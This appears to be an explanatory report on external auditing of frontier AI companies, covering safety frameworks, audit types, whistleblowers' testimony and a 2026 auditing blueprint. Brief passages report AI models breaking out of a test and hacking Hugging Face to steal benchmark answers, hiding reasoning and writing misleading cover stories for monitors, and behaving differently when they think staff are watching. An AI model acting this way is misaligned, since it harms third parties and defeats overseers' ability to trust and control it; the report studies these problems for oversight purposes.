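# External review of frontier AI companies' safety practices

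## What external review of an AI company means

External review of an AI company is any check of its safety claims or practices by people it does not employ. The reviewer may be a research nonprofit, an accounting firm, a government laboratory or a regulator, and may look at a single model or at how the whole company makes decisions. This report covers frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a company that stops improving its models can drop out of the group. Laws use their own definitions.

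Frontier AI companies have mostly decided for themselves whether their models were safe to build, use and sell. Some former employees argue that nobody should rely on these judgements, and the companies have begun to accept a degree of outside checking. Leading AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors' role is much less settled, because "audit" can mean several different jobs.

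### How a company checks itself

Self-review starts from a safety framework, a company's written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have followed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, frameworks commonly include security measures against theft of the model and capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that triggers extra protection once a model reaches it. These thresholds usually cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models acting on their own. Many of the measures are voluntary, although laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on them.

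OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's self-review procedure step by step. OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but the 2025 text is still a good guide to how the procedure works. The process covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High", the lower of two thresholds, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021.

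Before release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on the model, each with a score set in advance as a warning sign. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker would look for a way past the refusals. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for deeper work such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed it, the company compiles a Safeguards Report that describes how the harm could happen, the protection against each route, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders may test the model or attack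 its safeguards during this process, but only if OpenAI thinks it is warranted.

In September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the higher, "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability, the first OpenAI model to do so. The company also decided for itself that stronger safeguards would be enough to release the model.

At Anthropic, the central document is a risk report, an evidence-based written argument about how dangerous its current models are. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a report every three to six months and colleagues check it for flaws. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial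 stake in the company, learn of the decision afterwards. The two executives need their approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much the same danger anyway. The reports also cover some models in internal deployment, meaning use within the company, often before public release.

Reviewing an AI company's safety practices takes judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that the decision was getting harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". Engineers in aviation and nuclear power work to explicit numerical limits on risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI companies' frameworks typically contain no such limits. Without them, the conclusion depends a good deal on who is judging.

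### Three questions an outsider can ask

In an evaluation, an outside reviewer tests what a model can do or tends to do, to find out whether it is dangerous. In a compliance audit, the reviewer checks whether the company did what its own framework or the law requires. In an adequacy assessment, the reviewer judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. People often confuse the three, and a company that has passed one can easily sound as if it has passed them all.

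An invented company, Larkfield, is about to release a model and states that the model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under Larkfield's framework, the model must score below 50 per cent on a set of laboratory questions, and outside virologists must spend two weeks trying to extract dangerous help from it. The model scores 38 per cent, the virologists get nothing useful, and the chief executive approves the release.

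An evaluator tests the model directly instead of reviewing the paperwork. She switches off its refusals and recruits volunteers with a basic science degree to attempt a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Half of them have the model and half have only a search engine. The two groups do equally badly, so her evidence supports the company's claim.

A compliance auditor checks whether a company followed its own rules, without testing the model. At Larkfield, the auditor reads the test logs and the virologists' invoices and finds that the virologists worked for only four days because the release date was moved earlier. Larkfield broke its own rule, even though its claim looks true.

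The adequacy assessor asks whether a company that followed these rules exactly would catch a dangerous model. She notices that the questions test textbook knowledge, but amateurs mostly fail in the lab, when an experiment goes wrong and they can't tell why. A model could score 38 per cent and still be excellent at troubleshooting experiments, so she thinks the rules are too weak, regardless of what happened this time.

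A year later Larkfield has a new model. The virologists get their full two weeks, the score is 41 per cent, and the compliance auditor finds no violations. But the evaluator's volunteers now finish the laboratory task twice as often with the model as without it. Larkfield has passed its compliance audit with a dangerous product because of the flaw that the adequacy assessor had pointed out. Evaluators can also be wrong, usually by underestimating what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since users keep finding better ways to draw them out.

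Compliance findings tend to be mundane. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy and listed where it had not followed the policy exactly. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe of the three-day delay but less obvious for the missing techniques, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. A compliance auditor would have recorded a breach under the old rule and a pass under the new one, even if Anthropic had kept testing at the same pace.

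A compliance audit is only as demanding as the policy it checks, and the company writes that policy. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The current version provides for a third-party review about once a year that will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic is also experimenting with outside reviewers who comment on the reasoning in its risk reports and on the overall level of risk, which is much closer to an adequacy assessment. The policy requires this deeper review only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information.

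Outsiders can attempt an adequacy assessment without any access to the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks from their public text. It gives Anthropic 25 per cent for board oversight of risk because the board plays a role but has no dedicated risk committee. Such a grade is useful, but it doesn't show whether anyone inside the company follows the framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside checks on this remain limited, partly because no standardised external audit exists.

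### Who the reviewers are

The best-known outside testers are small specialist organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do without human help, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names both, along with Transluce and Goodfire, as assessors who would work inside the company. Such organisations know the technology, and their power comes from a contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts, and that the developer can influence the timing and scope of the work and what the assessors publish. An evaluator who objects can refuse the job or complain in public, as far as the contract allows.

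Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, consider commercial assurance firms as possible reviewers, including the Big Four accounting firms, security auditors and law firms. For a more ambitious review, they suggest pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm. The pairing makes sense because accountants are good at checking whether a committee met and what information it had, but much less good at judging whether a biology test was useful. Commercial firms also depend on their clients' fees. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair for any reviewer a client can replace.

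Governments have their own testing institutes, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Government testers do not need a company's repeat business, and they can handle secrets that private testers cannot. OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting. But unless a law makes an institute's findings binding, a company can release a model even after the institute reports a danger.

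A regulator gets its power from statute. Depending on the law, it can demand documents, order changes or impose fines, and the company cannot end the relationship. The regulator may still rely on the company's own account of the facts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind California's AI law as one in which companies design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies get the power to verify it.

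Another candidate is a standards body that would sit somewhere between the industry and the state. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, which would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed the idea in an essay, modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police one another.

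### Why publishing the evidence is not enough

Publishing more would let experts around the world debate much of what companies know, and Brundage and colleagues think companies could and should publish more than they do. Publication is simpler than external review, but it can't replace it because it doesn't work for the material that matters most. If Larkfield's virologists got a usable answer out of the model, the transcript would be the best evidence of the danger, but publishing it would also reveal part of the recipe. Publishing test questions would make the results less reliable, because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well or badly for reasons unrelated to its real ability.

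Companies already withhold this kind of material. Brundage and colleagues note that developers withhold details of how an attacker might use their models for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic lists public safety among its reasons for redacting a risk report, alongside legal duties, personal privacy and the protection of trade secrets. The table of contents of its first risk report under the current policy lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]". Only someone who has read the redacted pages can tell whether they contain dangerous information about a pathogen or something that would embarrass the company, so Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are reasonable.

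The public also never gets to test many things, most obviously models that a company is using only internally. Even for a released model, companies seldom publish enough detail with a score to show the test conditions or whether they left out a worse result.

Every outsider with access to a company's security arrangements is another person who can leak them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They suggest safeguards used in other sensitive industries, such as supervised reading rooms and a log of every file a reviewer opens. These reduce the risk but don't remove it. A company can also cite security to keep a reviewer from seeing something that is merely awkward.

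### Five questions to put to any arrangement

Two schemes can both be called independent audits and have almost nothing else in common. Readers can tell them apart by asking five questions.

1. Who picks the reviewer, and who pays? A company that can drop an unwelcome reviewer has a hold over the next one. For reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on it and similar companies, and the trust must approve the choice.

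2. What may the reviewer see? At the shallow end Homewood and colleagues put organisation charts and published policies. Further in come internal reports and staff interviews, and at the deep end the company's code and monitoring systems. A reviewer who sees only the policies can confirm that a rule exists, and little more.

3. What standard does the reviewer apply? It may be the company's own framework, a law, or the reviewer's judgement of what is safe. Companies have views on this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to.

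4. Who reads the full report? The public may get a detailed account, a summary, or just the news that a review took place, while the board or a government reads the rest. Much depends on whether the company has a redaction right, the power to remove information from a reviewer's report before publication. Timing counts as well: one of OpenAI's principles would give the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

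5. What follows a bad finding? Possibly nothing. In the lightest scheme that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company delays no action at all, and even in their most thorough one it holds back only certain actions until it complies in key areas. Where a law stands behind the review, a bad finding may bring a fine or an order. Where none does, the decision goes back to the executives who approved the model in the first place.

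## The former employees' case against self-review

Much of the case against leaving safety decisions to executives comes from their former employees, especially those from OpenAI, who began to speak publicly in the spring of 2024. Few had done so earlier, partly because of a contract.

### The exit agreement and the letter

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, Piper (2024) reported that the agreement barred them from ever criticising the company, and that even admitting it existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

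Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon apologised. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that the clause should never have been in any document, and that he hadn't known about it. Leaked company papers then showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the threat, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported. Executives can sign a form without noticing every clause, so the signatures don't settle whether Altman knew. But the company's leaders left the threat in place until a journalist exposed it. OpenAI then promised not to take equity from its critics.

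William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2024, signed the agreement so he could keep the right to sell his shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused to sign when he left in April, even though he believed he was giving up millions. TIME interviewed both men that June. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people.

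Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems that might outwit their supervisors, resigned in May. He complained that safety had taken a "backseat" to new products. He had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time and wanted far more of the company's effort to go into security, monitoring and preparation for the next models. Leike moved to Anthropic, so his objection was to how OpenAI was run, not to building advanced AI.

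On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, four of whom still worked at OpenAI. The signatories wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that specially designed company structures would not change this. That was a pointed remark, since a nonprofit board governed OpenAI. They asked companies for four commitments:

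1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that a person has earned.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns with the public if they protect trade secrets.
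4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel for complaints existed, staff should try it first. They wanted an independent organisation to receive complaints, but they did not ask for an audit or for the organisation to have any right to inspect.

### Testimony to the Senate

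Saunders went further on 17 September 2024, when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee about his three years at OpenAI. His most concrete charge was that there were long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony*). The senators had only his word for this, which an outside security review could have confirmed or refuted.

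Saunders also accused OpenAI of repeatedly putting deployment ahead of rigour. A few days earlier, the company had announced o1, a model that could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He called it the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk. He did not accuse OpenAI of missing this risk, and he credited it with pioneering some of the tests, but he feared it would miss a dangerous ability in a later model.

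Under questioning at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, Saunders said that OpenAI's haste arose because it would often promise customers a release date and only then work out how much safety testing to do (transcript in Hendrix, 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*). He said the company was also reluctant to adopt security measures that slowed its researchers, because one of its goals was "research velocity". The Superalignment team, where he had worked, no longer existed, he said, and its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources. While still at OpenAI, he had put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10 per cent or more, and he was not comfortable staying at a company that didn't take that risk seriously enough.

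Saunders asked Congress to protect whistleblowers and to give them a clear point of contact in government. He wanted the law to require third-party testing before and after deployment, with the results shared. He endorsed Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's proposals for an independent oversight organisation and compulsory transparency. He wanted capability thresholds, which companies had begun to adopt voluntarily, to be legally binding. Saunders expected difficulty to arise when a system had cost billions and still had unresolved safety problems.

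Helen Toner, who testified beside him, had never been an OpenAI employee but sat on its nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023. In *Written testimony*, Toner (2024) argued that serving on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She gave the senators two examples. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board that it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event, and insiders later complained that the company had not fully carried out its safety commitments. Toner took both examples from public reporting, and the second happened after she had left the board.

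Toner proposed compulsory audits for some AI systems and a federal authority to license the auditors, which was closer to external review than anything in the June letter. An auditor could see confidential material that a company can't publish, which she called a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency. In a talk that April, she had said that companies should not be "grading their own homework", according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies*.

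Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, but two other witnesses had worked elsewhere. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, said that safety staff get fewer promotions because nobody can prove that the disaster they prevented would have happened. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, recalled an acquaintance who avoided safety teams for that reason.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years, mostly blamed competition. According to OODA Loop's *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, he reasoned that no company knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow human goals, and that the faster companies race, the less likely anyone is to find out in time. Adler later drew attention to OpenAI's commitment to test specially trained versions of its models to learn how dangerous a determined person could make them, which outsiders could not easily check. Goldbach (2025)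 reported that OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, on an older and weaker model. Adler said the public deserved to know if OpenAI was not keeping the commitment, and a compliance auditor with the test records could have told them.

### The argument in five premises

None of the insiders set out the whole argument in one place, but it has five premises:

1. Companies hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their models are.
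2. Competition rewards speed.
3. Staff who see a problem have a duty of secrecy.
4. Whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and careless AI development is often legal.
5. Boards cannot reliably restrain executives, because others can overrule them.

If all five are true, outsiders can't judge a company's safety claims, and the insiders who can judge them have good reasons to keep quiet or too little power to act, so someone independent should check those claims.

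Few people dispute that companies hold most of the evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", which its staff were using heavily for coding and other work (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Outsiders had no way to examine it. The letter's complaint that companies owed governments almost no information is now partly out of date, because California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws. But companies don't always know what their own models are doing, and when they don't, they can't judge them well. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an unusual case in which two of its models had broken out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Hugging Face had caught the intrusion and called in law enforcement days before OpenAI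 connected it to its own testing.

The evidence on competition is more mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" rivals. Refusing business can also hurt a company. After a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of the company's models, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

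But companies do sometimes slow down. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 over possible cyberattack abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Rinehart's *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) argues that the pressure to release models has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for controlling them. This argument is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a model that ignores instructions, but weaker for rare disasters, whose victims may never have bought the product. Adler argued in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in April 2025 against relying on a "race to the top" and called for minimum safety practices that would bind every company. He also proposed a minimum testing period, so that a careful company would not fall behind a hasty one.

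The former employees' premise of secrecy was strong in 2024 but is weaker now. OpenAI has dropped its threat to former employees' equity, and in September 2026 researchers still working at Anthropic warned of human extinction under their own names. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted one of them, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Critics suspected that these were hype meant to raise the companies' valuations. Axios took the warnings seriously but conceded that they were "impossible to validate or appraise". Staff can now voice their fears publicly, but they still risk losing their jobs, and confidentiality agreements still make it risky to publish the test results behind those fears. Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) treated OpenAI's latest firings as evidence against self-policing,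 though Koch's organisation supports AI whistleblowers and is hardly neutral.

The insiders were right that whistleblower law in the United States had a gap in 2024. Toner told the senators that an employee with a serious worry would have to guess whether it counted as a securities matter or fell under some other statute. Kokotajlo likewise complained that there were hardly any rules on AI development for a company to break. State laws have begun to fill the gap with their own whistleblower clauses.

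The case that boards are weak rests largely on one episode. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to quit, Altman returned within days, and most of the board lost their seats. A law firm later found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and two new directors praised his openness with them. Employees forced the reversal, and the dispute was not over whether to release a particular model. The episode therefore shows that a board may be unable to use its strongest power, but not that executives routinely ignore boards on safety. The launch in India is a smaller incident but more relevant, because Microsoft bypassed a body whose job was to approve releases. A chief executive may not need to overrule anyone, because, as Marcus pointed out in *What former employees of OpenAI are worried about* in August 2024, no law required a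 chief executive to consult the board before releasing a dangerous model.

### How the companies and their staff replied

Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to the June letter as soon as it appeared. Achiam wrote that safety work depends on trust, and that colleagues have to know that "we will keep their confidences". If people expect a leak, they may stop writing down their doubts or stop inviting sceptics to meetings. TIME's reporters answered that this assumes responsible leaders, which recent events had put in question. Their reply is fair, but Achiam's worry would remain even at a well-run company. The worry applies more to public disclosure than to external review, because an auditor who reads the internal doubts and keeps them confidential does much less harm to trust than an employee who posts them online.

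OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate. A few days before the letter, it had set up a Safety and Security Committee, which VentureBeat noted included many of the company's board members. Saunders thought this typical, and told TIME that Altman had a seat on every body that might have overseen him.

Altman had earlier assured the Senate that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and engaged outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits". Senator Hawley asked Toner whether that was accurate. She replied that one could fairly describe the company's activities that way, but the real questions were how much checking was enough, who decided, and what incentives those people had. A company can truthfully report a safety review whether its safety team joined the project at the start or saw it two weeks before launch.

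The companies have since opened up further. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to validate its claims and protect against blind spots, much the same reason its critics give. But OpenAI still controls the terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot programme looked much more restrictive. Internal reforms are also easy to undo. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismantled another safety-related group, its mission alignment team, in February 2026.

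### Outside review or better whistleblowing?

Gag clauses and gaps in whistleblower law are reasons to adopt the June letter's four commitments and pass better statutes, but they don't show that anyone needs an auditor. If the only problem were that staff can't speak safely, the remedy would be to let them speak.

The case for outside review rests on the other premises. Even with perfect legal protection for staff, the company would hold the evidence, face pressure to move fast, and answer to a board that may be weak. Whistleblowing also depends on somebody noticing a problem. At the invented company Larkfield, an employee could have reported that the virologists stopped early, but perhaps nobody there would have noticed that the test questions were the wrong ones. A lack of whistleblowers is weak evidence that a company is safe, since employees may be silent out of fear.

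External reviewers also need whistleblowers, because an auditor sees mostly what the company shows. An employee who can talk in confidence may be the only person who knows what the company left out. Saunders and Toner asked for both external review and whistleblower protections, and the evidence supports both.

The former employees' argument supports only some kinds of outside review. An auditor whom the company pays and binds to secrecy would be in much the same position as its employees. That is why Saunders wanted testing to be compulsory and the results shared, and why Toner wanted a federal authority to license auditors. In an essay on how companies should make high-risk decisions, Saunders also wrote that these decisions must at least involve people without a conflict of interest. He added that companies shouldn't let the danger of leaks to an enemy override other concerns unless they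 can name a specific threat.

Toner's testimony also raises a problem for her own proposal. She told the senators that the science of measuring AI risk was extremely immature, and that there was no neutral method for settling disagreements between experts. An auditor would then have no better way to measure risk than the company has. This is a serious objection to adequacy assessments but a much weaker one to compliance audits, which can check simple facts such as how many days the virologists worked. The best answer is that when the evidence leaves room for judgement, it matters more that the person judging has nothing to gain from a release.

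### What staff said in 2026

The 2024 protest came from a handful of people, nearly half of them anonymous. Two years later, their former bosses were also signing letters. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, had 1,171 signatories who worked at frontier AI companies, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Jan Leike.

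The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress. They did not ask any company to slow down yet or mention audits, but they confirmed the former employees' point about competition, writing that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. An agreement to slow down would also need outside checks. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported experts' view that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that can verify a slowdown and bind everyone at once. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi) reproduced a company statement in which OpenAI endorsed the general aim.

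A company that signs such a letter can keep judging its own models in the meantime. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar imbalance in OpenAI's regulatory proposal from that June, which detailed how federal law should override state law but specified much less about how to measure danger or who would do the assessing.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit that autumn and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted releases to have "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

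In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain or control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

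These two dozen sources are anonymous, and their views don't show how many of their colleagues agree. The companies did not dismiss the concerns. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. Only people with access to the models and the test records could tell whether those steps are enough.

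People at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing the most powerful models and use them only internally. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An internal model would also go unexamined by any reviewer whose job begins when a company prepares a public release.

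## The January 2026 blueprint for auditing AI companies

The former employees asked for outside review but said little about how to do it. The fullest answer so far is *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage, who also left OpenAI in 2024, and 47 co-authors, including Steven Adler. The paper sets out what an auditor should examine, how long the work would take and roughly what it would cost. Brundage and his colleagues concede that nobody can yet carry out the most thorough audits they describe.

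### Brundage and AVERI

Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, where he led the policy research and AGI readiness teams. He came away thinking that companies were making up the norms of outside testing as they went along. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) quoted him as saying that they "kind of write their own rules". He contrasted this with vacuum cleaners, whose batteries are tested for fire risk by independent laboratories.

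In 2025 Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched publicly alongside the paper. AVERI is a nonprofit think tank that wants every frontier AI company to undergo serious outside audits. It does not plan to sell audits itself, though in *The Launch of AVERI* Brundage made an exception for a few pilot projects to show that new methods work. He expects accounting and testing firms, or new start-ups, to sell audits while AVERI works on standards, tools and policy. This split makes sense because an institute that helps write the rules for auditors would have a conflict of interest if it competed with them for clients.

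At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include the philanthropic funders Halcyon Futures and Coefficient Giving, the nonprofit Fathom, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the AI Underwriting Company, Craig Falls, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies have also given money, but no executives have. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

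These precautions don't remove every conflict of interest. The AI Underwriting Company insures AI risks and would benefit if audits became normal. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that might be hired to do the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing firm UL Solutions. Their estimates of cost and feasibility therefore deserve some caution, although the authors are frank about what auditors can't do.

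### What the auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep access to information that the company doesn't publish. Such an audit would combine the work of the evaluator, the compliance auditor and the adequacy assessor who visited Larkfield. The standards would be the law and the best practice in the industry, and experts would write extra criteria where existing rules give too little guidance.

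The audit would cover deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a model deleting files or escaping control; theft of models or data; and harm from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or self-harm. Companies' own frameworks only partly cover the last category, and the California and New York laws leave it out. The authors compared their list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The list covered all of them except cases that did little damage or didn't involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars. The authors deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

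Their central argument is that an auditor should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can badly mislead the auditor about the rest. They call this an abstraction error. An auditor might inspect the public chatbot without learning that staff use a riskier version internally. A company can change a model's behaviour without altering the model itself, by loosening a filter or connecting the model to the web. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may do harm once someone builds it into software that takes long chains of actions. A company may also guard its public service well but badly protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the safeguards. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

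The auditor also looks at computing hardware and governance. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, and a gap in the records may point to an undisclosed model. Governance includes who approves a release, what incentives the people who wrote a safety report had, and whether staff describe a habit of cutting corners. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses the same shift from models to organisations and the weaknesses of the two state laws.

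### The four assurance levels

Audits vary widely in depth, so the blueprint grades them from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The level describes how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
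| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose guesses, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

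Suppose Larkfield claims that none of its models, public or internal, would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company ran its biology test on the public model six times and reported only the most reassuring score. Its researchers also have a private version with extra training in laboratory work and no refusals, and it is excellent at troubleshooting failed experiments. The claim is false, but an outsider would have to investigate to find out.

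An auditor working at AAL-1 studies one system. She questions the public model through an API, the connection that lets other software use it. She can compare several versions, read the model's written reasoning and switch off the filters that block harmful requests. Larkfield gives her an organisation chart, an outline of its safeguards and interviews with a few key staff. She relies on the company's own statements for almost everything else. She would catch a model that gave dangerous answers under standard tests, or a policy that plainly contradicted the paperwork. She finds neither at Larkfield, and can truthfully report that she found no evidence in three weeks of testing that this model gives dangerous help, but she learns nothing about the five missing scores or the private version.

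Even her modest finding depends on the model behaving normally under test. Researchers at Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who they believe is talking to them, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. The models tended to be more cautious with AI company staff. The effects were small on average, but the newer models' reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised someone, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

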